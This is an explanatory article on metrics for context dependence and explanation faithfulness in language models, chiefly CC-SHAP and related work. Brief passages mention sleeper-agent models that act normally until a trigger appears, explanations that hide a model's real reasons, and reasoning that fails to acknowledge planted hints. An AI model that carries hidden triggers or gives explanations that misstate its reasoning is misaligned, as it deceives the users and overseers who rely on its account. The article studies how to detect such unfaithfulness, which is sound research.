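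A model can write an unlimited number of answers, so researchers usually compare its next-token probabilities with and without the context. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes a method that decides, token by token, which of the two predictions to rely on. It treats a low Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions as a sign that the context has little effect on the next token. Since two distributions can also agree because both are uncertain, the method also checks the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up. For a longer answer, researchers can average the divergence over its tokens. This average covers the alternatives to each token, given the ones before it, but not answers that would have differed from the start.

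### A test of two of these measures

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared log-probability with Jensen-Shannon divergence for finding sentences in a model's answer that the supplied documents don't support. For each sentence, Bouke took the average log-probability of its tokens with the documents in the prompt and subtracted the average without them. A sentence that draws on the documents should become less likely without them, so a sentence with a small gap may not be supported.

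The main dataset, RAGTruth, contributed 600 answers with 4,191 sentences. Human annotators had marked 534 of these sentences as containing unsupported content. Six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters computed the probabilities. Bouke measured how often a random unsupported sentence ranked as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing would score 0.5. The gap scored between 0.717 and 0.745, with the best result from the largest model. With that model, two measures based on Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 0.65 and 0.61, both below perplexity at 0.66. Perplexity reflects how improbable a sentence is with the documents present and needs no second run.

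Part of the reason may be that the divergence has no sign. If a sentence contradicts the documents, removing the documents can make it more likely. The gap is then negative, which correctly marks the sentence as suspicious. The divergence would just be large, which this test treats as evidence of support. Bouke didn't test this explanation.

The gap did worse on RAGBench, a set of short-answer questions, scoring 0.603. Bouke attributes this to knowledge overlap, meaning that removing the passage changes little if a model can answer from memory. That is plausible, but RAGBench also had the longest contexts, and about a quarter of its cases were truncated to 1,800 tokens, so the study can't separate the effect of overlap from that of long or truncated contexts.

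These scores don't show how accurately the gap measures dependence. The annotators judged whether the documents supported a sentence, which is corroborative attribution, while the gap measures contributive attribution. If the model could have produced a supported sentence from memory, the gap is correctly small, but these scores treat it as an error. The gap also applies only to the model that computes the probabilities, and none of the six models had written the answers. Using a separate model makes it possible to check answers from a model whose probabilities are not public, but not to find out what that model relied on.

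The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. Two runs of the smallest model took about 1/47 of the computation needed to prompt a 14-billion-parameter model to judge each sentence, although the judge was considerably more accurate (0.853 against 0.717).

### The context's share of all contributions

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, proposed a measure of proportion for models that take both images and text. Earlier researchers had removed the image and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. If the model was wrong both times, accuracy didn't change, even if the image had led to the wrong answer. MM-SHAP instead computes a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, and divides the summed absolute values for one kind of input by the sum for both. The same formula can compare context with question:

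$$\text{context share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in C} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in Q} |\phi_j|}$$

The question's tokens have to be players here, because otherwise the share would always be 100%. With the context as one player and the question as another, as before, the Berlin document has a share of 6%, which seems reasonable. The museum leaflet has a share of 52%, although without it the probability of "nine" would fall from 0.95 to 0.02. When an answer depends on both the context and the question, each gets roughly half, so a share of 52% doesn't mean that the model would do half as well without the context.

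A share can also be high when the context has almost no total effect. In the invented cases below, the parts don't interact, so each Shapley value is the amount that part adds to the answer's probability.

| Case | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Question | Total context effect | Context share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context matters | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Answer nearly certain anyway | 0.009 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 90% |
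| Passages contradict each other | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 94% |

The first two cases have the same share because dividing by the sum removes the size of the effects. In the third, someone asks whether the museum opens on Mondays, and one passage says yes while the other says no. The probability of "yes" is 0.50 without the passages and 0.52 with them, but the context's share is 94% because taking absolute values adds the two opposing effects instead of letting them cancel. Parcalabescu and Frank drop the sign deliberately, because they want to know whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the prediction. Both passages are active here, so 94% is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how much the context changed the answer.

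A difference in length is also a problem when the formula compares the context with the question. Parcalabescu and Frank use more and smaller image patches for longer texts, so that the numbers of patches and text tokens stay similar. But a retrieved document may have 500 tokens and the question only 10. If sampling error gives each context token a score of 0.001 or -0.001, the absolute values add up to 0.5, and an irrelevant document could appear to dominate the answer.

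Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extended the measure to models that write answers of several tokens. They first convert the Shapley values for each output token into contribution ratios, as in CC-SHAP, and then average the ratios over the output. The conversion removes the size of the effects before the share is computed. Because they average the ratios before taking absolute values, opposite effects of the same input token can also cancel. An input token with a ratio of 0.5 for one output token and −0.5 for the next gets a contribution of zero, even though it affected both.

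## How does CC-SHAP compare an answer with its explanation?

Unlike MM-SHAP, CC-SHAP keeps the contributions of individual tokens separate. Parcalabescu and Frank, who presented it at the ACL conference in 2024, call it a measure rather than a test because it gives a number instead of a pass or fail.

### From Shapley values to a score

An answer's profile is the list of its average contribution ratios, one for each input token, as described in the section on Shapley values. The model then explains its answer, and the same calculation for the explanation's tokens gives the explanation's profile. CC-SHAP is one minus the cosine distance between the two profiles.

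Cosine distance is itself one minus the cosine similarity, so the two subtractions cancel. If $a_j$ is the contribution of input token $j$ to the answer and $e_j$ its contribution to the explanation, then

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

Suppose the input has three tokens, the answer has one and the explanation has two. The Shapley values below are invented.

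| | Input token 1 | Input token 2 | Input token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| **Answer profile** | **0.6** | **0.3** | **−0.1** |
| Explanation, first token: Shapley values | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Explanation, first token: ratios | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Explanation, second token: Shapley values | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Explanation, second token: ratios | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
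| **Explanation profile** | **0.2** | **0.3** | **0.5** |

Multiplying the two profiles entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.12 + 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.16. The square roots in the denominator are $\sqrt{0.46}$ and $\sqrt{0.38}$, or about 0.68 and 0.62. CC-SHAP is therefore 0.16 / (0.68 × 0.62), or about 0.38. The score is low mainly because input token 3 contributed most to the explanation but made the answer slightly less likely.

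In their 2025 paper on vision and language models, Parcalabescu and Frank write that a score of 1 means identical contributions, −1 means exactly opposite ones, and 0 means uncorrelated ones. The description of 0 isn't quite right, because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract the average from each profile. For example, the profiles (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) have a correlation of zero but a cosine similarity of 0.74, because every entry is positive. A score well above zero can therefore partly reflect that most input tokens push both outputs in the same direction.

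*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares cosine similarity with Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the tokens from largest to smallest contribution. With two attribution methods other than SHAP, the Spearman scores were consistently higher than the cosine scores and differed more between explanations of the same answer. The paper attributes the narrow range of the cosine scores to their sensitivity to the scale of the contributions. Scale here must mean the relative sizes within a profile, since multiplying every entry by the same positive factor doesn't change the cosine. In the three-token example, the explanation ranks the tokens in exactly the reverse order of the answer, so the Spearman correlation is −1, while CC-SHAP is 0.38. Three tokens are far too few for a meaningful rank correlation, but the example shows that the two measures can disagree about whether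 contributions are similar.

### Which prompt tokens count

A model needs a longer prompt to explain an answer than to give one. In an example that Parcalabescu and Frank use throughout their appendix, the model has to choose which of two statements is against common sense: (A) lobsters live in the ocean, or (B) lobsters live in the mountains. The chat version of Mistral 7B chooses B. To get a post-hoc explanation, Parcalabescu and Frank keep the question and answer in the prompt, ask why the model chose B, and supply the first words, "Explanation: Because". The model completes the sentence by explaining that lobsters are marine animals, adapted to the ocean and not to the mountains.

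Parcalabescu and Frank leave the request for an explanation out of the comparison because it appears only in the prompt for the explanation. Both profiles cover only the original input, and the contribution ratios are shares of that input's contributions alone. If the request were included, the two profiles would have different lengths, and the request might make up much of the explanation's profile.

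The drawback is that once "B" is in the prompt, the model can write much of its explanation from that letter and the statement it refers to. The original question may then affect the explanation a lot or hardly at all, but the profile is the same in both cases if the proportions are the same.

For a chain of thought, the prompt asks the model to put its thinking into words and ends with "Let's think step by step". CC-SHAP also leaves these instructions out of the comparison. In the paper's examples, the answer's profile comes from a separate run in which the model answers the question directly, so CC-SHAP compares the reasoning with an answer that the model gave without reasoning first.

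The model's direct answer can differ from its answer after a chain of thought. In the appendix's example, GPT-2 chooses B directly but A after its chain of thought, so the score compares the reasoning that preceded A with the answer B. Even when the answers agree, the comparison doesn't test whether the final answer depended on the reasoning. Other tests do this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it and checking whether the answer changes.

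### Why the score doesn't depend on the size of the effect

If the Shapley values for the answer in the three-token example were a hundred times smaller (0.0048, 0.0024 and −0.0008), their absolute values would add up to 0.008 instead of 0.80. Dividing by that sum would still give 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1.

| | Larger values | Smaller values |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.48, 0.24, −0.08 | 0.0048, 0.0024, −0.0008 |
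| Total effect of the input | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| Answer profile | 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 |
| CC-SHAP with the same explanation | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With the larger values, the input might have raised the probability of the answer from 0.30 to 0.94. With the smaller ones, it might have raised it from 0.93 to just under 0.94, so the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without the input. CC-SHAP is the same in both cases, so it does not measure how much an answer depends on the context.

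Cosine similarity would ignore a difference in scale even without the ratios, because multiplying a whole profile by a constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by that same constant. The ratios matter only when an output has several tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank introduced them because Shapley values vary with each output token's probability and base value.

CC-SHAP can also overstate how much an answer and its explanation draw on the same passages, because both profiles include the question's tokens. Suppose the question contributes 0.9 to both the answer and the explanation. The remaining 0.1 comes from the first sentence of a document for the answer, and from the second sentence for the explanation. The profiles are then (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and CC-SHAP is 0.99. If the profiles covered only the document, the score would be 0. Researchers who want to know whether an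 answer and its explanation draw on the same passages should therefore compare the context tokens separately, and report the total context effect alongside the result.

### Does a faithful explanation have to draw on the same tokens?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute to it in a similar way as to the answer. A model may have learned to produce explanations that sound right, and any feature of the input could influence what it writes. If the features that influence the explanation differ from the ones that led to the answer, the two come from different processes, and the explanation may hide the real reasons for the answer.

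CC-SHAP's comparison is based on feature importance agreement, an idea from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020). Wiegreffe and colleagues trained versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to give both an answer and a short explanation. They used three datasets, two of commonsense questions and one in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They found the input tokens that mattered most to the answer by measuring how sensitive its raw score was to tiny changes in each token's numerical representation, and did the same for the explanation.

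Wiegreffe and colleagues then masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that mattered most to the explanation and trained a new model on what was left. On all three datasets, this model answered less accurately than one trained with random tokens masked. Masking the tokens that mattered most to the answer also made the explanations worse than random masking did. They judged an explanation by how much it helped another model find the correct answer.

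In a second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the input. If answers and explanations are closely linked inside the model, both should break down at about the same level of noise, and they did. The researchers called the two tests a "necessary sanity check" and did not claim that passing makes an explanation faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the thresholds for passing were loose and that some design choices were not well justified.

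Wiegreffe and colleagues also set a much weaker condition than CC-SHAP does. They asked only whether tokens that matter to one output matter more to the other than random tokens do, and they would accept a clear effect in one direction. They measured this over whole datasets, whereas CC-SHAP compares the proportions token by token for a single example. An explanation can therefore score well below 1 on CC-SHAP even if it would satisfy the weaker condition.

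A faithful explanation might depend on different parts of the input than the answer does. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that explanations of commonsense answers have to add knowledge that isn't in the input. One of their questions asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the human-written explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A model that writes such a sentence has to produce words for the missing step as well as for the parts of the question that mattered. Some of the words will depend on tokens that had little to do with the choice of answer. For example, if a question is about someone called Anna, the explanation may mention her name, which the model can only get from the input, even though the answer might be the same for anyone.

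A token can also be essential to the answer but almost irrelevant to a good explanation. In the lobster question, the word "against" determines which statement is correct, because without it the correct statement would be the one that fits common sense. But "lobsters are marine animals" is a good explanation either way. When the model writes that explanation, the choice of B is already in the prompt, so "against" may have little further effect. The word influences the explanation mainly through the answer, which CC-SHAP leaves out of the profile.

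An explanation that draws on extra tokens is usually less worrying than one that ignores tokens the answer depended on, but cosine similarity doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose an answer depends equally on two of four tokens. An explanation that depends equally on all four, and one that depends on only one of the original two, both have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the answer.

| | Profile | CC-SHAP |
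|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | |
| Explanation that draws on two additional tokens | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Explanation that draws on only one of the original two | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 |

The first explanation might well be a faithful one that includes some background. The second ignores half of what the answer depended on.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more general way to state the objection. It argues that every measure of faithfulness assumes a particular reading of what an explanation claims, and that this assumption must be justified for each use. Requiring similar contributions for faithfulness assumes that an explanation claims the answer came from the same tokens the model used to write the explanation. Most people would instead read "because lobsters are marine animals" as a claim about why the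 model chose B, which can be true even if the model needed other tokens to write the explanation.

The condition would be more defensible if it required only that tokens with a large effect on the answer usually have some effect on the explanation. This would allow for additional tokens, and for exceptions such as "against". It would also fit better with the later paper, where Parcalabescu and Frank concede that nobody can say exactly how positive or negative the contributions should be, although they should certainly not be zero. The condition has no threshold, so there is no score at which an explanation fails it. Their first paper highlights averages of at least 0.10 as high and of −0.10 or less as low, but gives no reason to think that explanations become unfaithful at either value. A low score is a reason to check which tokens differ between the two profiles.

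### The same profile from different computations

We can't tell from a high CC-SHAP score how the model produced the answer and the explanation. As a simplified example, suppose the context has two sentences. The model gives the answer a probability of 1 when both sentences are present and 0 otherwise. It gives the explanation a probability of 1 when at least one sentence is present and 0 when neither is.

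| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of the answer | Probability of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only the first | 0 | 1 |
| only the second | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Whichever sentence comes second adds 1 for the answer, and whichever comes first adds 1 for the explanation. Averaged over the two orders, each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases, so the profiles are identical and CC-SHAP is 1. Yet the model needed both sentences for the answer, while either one was enough for the explanation. Shapley values reduce the pattern of effects to one number per source, so different patterns can give the same numbers.

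Parcalabescu and Frank make the same point about the inside of the model. A model might use entirely different parameters to produce an answer and a consistent explanation, or use the same parameters and still contradict itself. They mention "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a certain trigger appears in the prompt, as models whose consistent behaviour could hide something quite different.

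The score also does not depend directly on what the explanation says. "The concerts are the reason the museum stays open until nine" and "The concerts are not the reason the museum stays open until nine" differ by one word, and at most one of them can be a faithful account of the model's answer. They would probably still have similar profiles, since both depend on the sentence about the concerts.

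### Advantages and cost

Ignoring the explanation's meaning has a practical benefit, which is clearest in comparison with older tests. In the counterfactual test by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, a helper model inserts words into the input to make the tested model change its answer. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation fails. When the first lobster statement became "Lobsters in the least live in the ocean", the base version of Llama 2 13B switched from A to B. It explained that it is absurd to think lobsters live in the mountains. This explanation failed because it didn't mention "in the least", even though B is the correct answer.

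Such a test needs suitable edits, and a person or program has to judge whether the explanation mentions them. Searching for the exact words is easy but misses paraphrases. It can also be hard to tell whether a free-form answer has changed. In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a vision and language model first located a horse "on the sidewalk" and then, after an irrelevant phrase was added to the question, at a "city intersection". The second answer was more accurate, but both might describe the same place.

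CC-SHAP needs no specially written edits, annotated data or additional training, and it works for both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. It still alters the input, because computing Shapley values involves masking tokens, but the masking is random, so nobody has to search for an edit that changes the answer. This helps when testing weak models such as GPT-2, which often give the same answer whatever the edit and can therefore look perfectly consistent in tests that rely on such edits.

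Parcalabescu and Frank also see it as an advantage that CC-SHAP gives a continuous score and two profiles. The score shows how far an explanation differs from its answer and the profiles show where, while a pass-or-fail result shows neither. For instance, the profiles can show that the explanation depended heavily on a name that had no effect on the answer.

Because CC-SHAP ignores meaning, it can give a poor explanation a high score. In the chain-of-thought version of the lobster question, Mistral's reasoning was sensible and scored 0.053. The chat version of Falcon 7B reasoned that lobsters live in both places and that neither statement is against common sense, then chose A, and scored 0.151. GPT-2 only listed questions such as "What is the problem?" and "What is the solution?", and scored 0.425, the highest of the three. Three examples don't establish a pattern, and an incoherent explanation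 may still be consistent with how a weak model chose its answer. But the examples do show that the score isn't a reliable way to judge the quality of an explanation.

CC-SHAP's main practical drawback is its computing time. It takes about four minutes per example, so 100 examples take nearly seven hours. The test that adds a hint to the prompt needs only two runs of the model, while one that paraphrases part of the chain of thought takes about three minutes per example because a helper model must do the rewriting. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the time is justified because CC-SHAP requires no further work to interpret what the model wrote. CC-SHAP also requires the probabilities of the output tokens, which companies that offer models only through an online interface often don't provide. For this reason, and because thousands of paid runs would be expensive, Parcalabescu and Frank tested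 only models that anyone can download.

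## What has CC-SHAP found about the explanations of language models?

Before CC-SHAP, researchers had devised several tests of whether a model's explanations are faithful, but had tried them on different models and data, so it was hard to tell whether the tests agreed. Parcalabescu and Frank ran these tests and CC-SHAP on the same models and questions, and called the results the Comparative Consistency Bank.

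The bank covers 11 models that anyone can download: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion parameters, and the much older GPT-2. All except GPT-2 come in two versions, a base model that continues text and a chat model trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered 100 questions from each of five tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The lobster question comes from ComVE. The other three tasks involve judging causes, working out what a pronoun refers to, and putting five objects in order. These models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

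### What the older tests do

Parcalabescu and Frank mention eight existing tests but name only seven. All seven change something and check what happens to the answer.

| Test | What the experimenter does | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | inserts words into the question | the answer stays the same, or the new explanation mentions the words |
| Input from explanation | builds a new question out of the explanation | the answer stays the same |
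| Biasing features | adds a hint that favours a wrong answer | the answer stays the same, or the chain of thought mentions the hint |
| Early answering | cuts the chain of thought short | the answer changes |
| Filler tokens | replaces the chain of thought with dots | the answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | puts a mistake into the chain of thought | the answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the start of the chain of thought | the answer stays the same |

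The tests give very different results for the same model. On e-SNLI, the base version of Llama 2 7B passed the biasing features test on 1% of the questions and the counterfactual edits test on 65%. GPT-2 passed the biasing features and paraphrasing tests every time, and never passed early answering, filler tokens or adding mistakes. This is because GPT-2, as mentioned earlier, keeps its answer whatever the edit, which counts as a pass in the first two tests and a failure in the other three.

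### Most averages are close to zero

CC-SHAP gives less extreme results. These are the average scores for post-hoc explanations on two of the tasks:

| Model | e-SNLI, base | e-SNLI, chat | Causal judgement, base | Causal judgement, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
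| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The scale runs from −1 to 1, so all of these averages are close to the middle. The bank contains 110 CC-SHAP averages, one for each combination of 11 models, five tasks and two kinds of explanation, and 100 of them lie between −0.20 and 0.20. The mean of all 110 is about 0.03. The lowest is −0.37, for the base Mistral model's chains of thought on the ordering task, and the highest is 0.35, for GPT-2's chains of thought on ComVE.

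Taken at face value, this means that the answers and the explanations mostly depended on different input tokens. But random errors in the Shapley values also push the scores towards zero. This problem is probably worst when a model is nearly guessing, since the real effects of the input may then be small. Many of these models were nearly guessing. On e-SNLI, six of the 11 did no better than the 33% expected by chance when they answered directly.

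### Chat models against base models

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that chat models are more self-consistent than base models. CC-SHAP scores strongly support this for Llama 2 and Mistral, where the chat version has the higher average in 28 of 30 comparisons. For Falcon, the chat version has the higher average in only 11 of 20, about what would be expected by chance.

The difference may not come entirely from training, because the chat models' prompts also contained markers for the user's and the model's turns. The older tests also don't clearly show an advantage for chat models. On e-SNLI, the base version of Llama 2 7B passes 47% of the time and the chat version 39%, averaged over the six older tests that apply to that task. An average over such different tests doesn't mean much, but it suggests that the advantage of chat models depends on the metric.

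With 100 questions, a rate near 50% on the pass-or-fail tests has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For CC-SHAP, the margin depends on how much the scores vary from question to question. If their standard deviation were 0.3, each average would have a margin of about 0.06, and the difference between two averages would have a margin of about 0.08. The gap between the two versions of Mistral on e-SNLI (0.26) would then be far too large to be explained by which questions were sampled. The gap in the opposite direction for Falcon 40B (0.09) would be borderline.

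The repeated runs described earlier varied little, but they all used the same 100 questions, so they don't settle this. The results of the older tests varied considerably even on the same questions, because they depend on the model's exact wording.

Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size but say they can't rule one out. Llama 2 and Falcon were the only models they tested in two sizes, so they could hardly have detected a trend unless it was very strong.

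### Agreement with the older tests

Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether explanations with high CC-SHAP scores tend to pass the other tests. For each model and task, they computed the correlation between the CC-SHAP score and the result of each test, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. CC-SHAP correlated positively most often with the counterfactual edits test. The adding mistakes test had the second-highest number of positive correlations, but also the highest number of negative ones. Parcalabescu and Frank suspect this is because such tests depend on the quality of the edit and on whether the model understands it.

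They describe the correlation with counterfactual edits as substantial on all five tasks, which seems too generous. The average over all 55 combinations of model and task is about 0.07, and the average on e-SNLI is only 0.02. The highest is 0.42, for the chat version of Llama 2 13B on the pronoun task. With 100 questions, about nine of the 55 correlations should reach 0.10 by chance if the two measures are unrelated. In fact 23 did, while five were at −0.10 or below. So there is probably some relationship, but it's weak, and knowing that an explanation passed the counterfactual test would hardly help predict its CC-SHAP score.

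Parcalabescu and Frank also used CC-SHAP to see how an edit changes the two profiles. They inserted the word "outside" into a commonsense question about reading and compared the profiles before and after for five models. In four, the answer's profile stayed much the same while the explanation's changed markedly. In the fifth, GPT-2, neither changed much. They argue that tests should therefore examine the explanation more closely, since most older tests either ignore it or only search it for the inserted words. The suggestion is reasonable, but their evidence is a single question. The explanation's profile may also have changed simply because the models worded their explanations differently after the edit, and the new words depended on different parts of the question.

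### Models that also see images

In their 2025 paper, Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to four models that take an image and text as input and reply in text. All four have 7 billion parameters and date from October 2023 to August 2024. Three of the datasets (VQA, GQA and a balanced version of GQA) ask for a free-form answer to a question about a picture. In the others, including the benchmark VALSE, the model chooses which of two captions fits the picture. The tests again used 100 examples per dataset, probably because CC-SHAP is slow. For two of the models, it took about 25 minutes per example, or nearly 42 hours for 100 examples.

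They also computed the text's share of all contributions with MM-SHAP. The image's share is whatever remains.

| Model | Text share of answer, VQA | Text share of post-hoc explanation, VQA | CC-SHAP, VQA | CC-SHAP, captions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

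In all four models, the image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer. The difference ranged from 28 percentage points for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral to 2 for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest model. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the difference is larger for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations. Most of their results support this, but for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral on the three free-form datasets, the text's share was 2 to 3 points higher in chains of thought.

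They see an inconsistency in a model using the image to explain a decision for which it barely used the image. One possible reason is that explaining an answer about a picture usually involves describing the picture. A model asked how many dogs there are may need little from the image beyond their number to answer "two", but it has to write about the dogs to explain that answer. Such an explanation could be faithful and still have a low CC-SHAP score. Also, the text includes the question, so a text share of 97% doesn't mean that the image was nearly irrelevant.

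Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than models that handle only text. This is true of the caption tasks, where three of the four models have slightly negative averages. But on VQA, the same three score between −0.07 and 0.22, and mPLUG-Owl3 scores 0.43, which is higher than any average in the Comparative Consistency Bank. The bank contains no questions about pictures, so a difference between the two papers could come from the tasks as easily as from the models.

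The older tests were of little use on the free-form questions because they count any change in wording as a different answer, and the wording of a free-form answer nearly always changes a little. The three models tested on these questions therefore passed the early answering and adding mistakes tests 100% of the time and the paraphrasing test 0% of the time, the reverse of GPT-2's pattern.

### Much higher scores in later papers

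Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, used CC-SHAP to study quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. They tested chains of thought from models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. HealthFC consists of medical claims to check against a document, and ECQA of commonsense questions. Before quantization, the averages were:

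| Model | e-SNLI | HealthFC | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.843 | 0.772 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.819 | 0.804 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.835 | 0.808 | 0.553 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.876 | 0.826 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.742 | 0.745 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.741 | 0.409 | 0.895 |

On e-SNLI, the lowest of these averages is 0.741, while the highest average for chains of thought in the Comparative Consistency Bank is 0.18. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this gap means newer models explain themselves far better. Kuikel and colleagues wrote their own version of CC-SHAP and applied it to 40 emails, half of them phishing attempts. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 0.97, whereas the same model's averages in the Comparative Consistency Bank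 lie between −0.19 and 0.09.

The tasks differ, but a jump from about zero to almost the maximum for the same model suggests that the two implementations don't measure quite the same thing. Wang and colleagues' scores may also measure something slightly different. Until someone runs both implementations on the same examples, CC-SHAP scores from different papers shouldn't be compared.

Averages this close to 1 are puzzling, given the random errors in the Shapley values. The cause may be a few tokens that dominate both profiles, as in the earlier example where the question contributed 0.9 to each. The scores did not track how well the models detected phishing emails. Kuikel and colleagues found that Llama 2 recognised 40% of the phishing emails and Llama 3 8B recognised 30%, both with CC-SHAP scores above 0.95, while WizardLM-2 7B recognised 80% and scored between 0.12 and 0.19.

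When Wang and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5 14B to 4 bits per weight with a method called GPTQ, its pass rate on the biasing features test for e-SNLI fell from 90% to 42%, but its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895, the highest on that dataset. On average, quantization lowered CC-SHAP by 0.05, though the score of Llama 3 70B on e-SNLI fell from 0.741 to 0.278 with one 4-bit method.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models tend to give more faithful explanations. Their CC-SHAP scores support this for Qwen2.5 on ECQA, where the average rises steadily with size. But on e-SNLI the Qwen2.5 models score similarly, and the larger Llama 3 model scores no higher than the smaller one on any of the three datasets.

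### Reasoning models

There appear to be no published CC-SHAP scores for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The newest models with scores are Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, both from 2024, so the results are for models well behind the current ones.

The limited evidence about reasoning models comes from tests similar to the older ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention cues planted in the prompt significantly more often than other models do, but the exact rate is uncertain. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the responses that the hint had influenced, while an earlier study had found 39% for the same model. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. *RFEval* (2026) inserted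 flawed reasoning into the output of reasoning models and judged about half of the cases unfaithful. It too found that model size alone did not reliably predict faithfulness.

The older tests also do poorly at assessing individual chains of thought from newer models. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measured how well the tests' results agreed with its own labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a set of logic questions, the adding mistakes test scored 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

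Applying CC-SHAP to a reasoning model would take a lot of computation, because every run would have to calculate probabilities for a chain of thought that may be thousands of tokens long. Giving every output token equal weight in the average could also become a problem, because many tokens late in a long chain of thought probably depend much more on the reasoning just before them than on the original question.

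## Does a high CC-SHAP score show that an explanation is faithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank, who devised CC-SHAP, say that a high score does not show that an explanation is faithful. They hold that the metric, like the older tests, measures only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Faithful explanations may still tend to score higher than unfaithful ones. The Comparative Consistency Bank can't show whether they do, because it only compares the metrics with each other. Testing this requires pairs of explanations where the experimenter already knows which one is faithful, and such pairs are hard to get.

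### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get around this problem by editing the reasons into the models. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make two versions of a language model, one edited to hold the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is therefore faithful to the researcher version and unfaithful to the lawyer version.

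A good metric, applied to the researcher version, should give this explanation a higher score than "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer". Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a metric ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half. For $n$ pairs, where $u_i$ is the faithful explanation, $v_i$ the unfaithful one and $F$ the metric's score,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(u_i) > F(v_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(u_i) = F(v_i) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(u_i) < F(v_i) \end{cases}$$

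A metric that gave random scores would get 0.5. The idea comes from a 2022 paper by Chun Sik Chan and colleagues. They tested methods that score input tokens, so they could use random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random text wouldn't work for explanations written in words, so Zaman and Srivastava edit the model instead and call their version causal diagnosticity.

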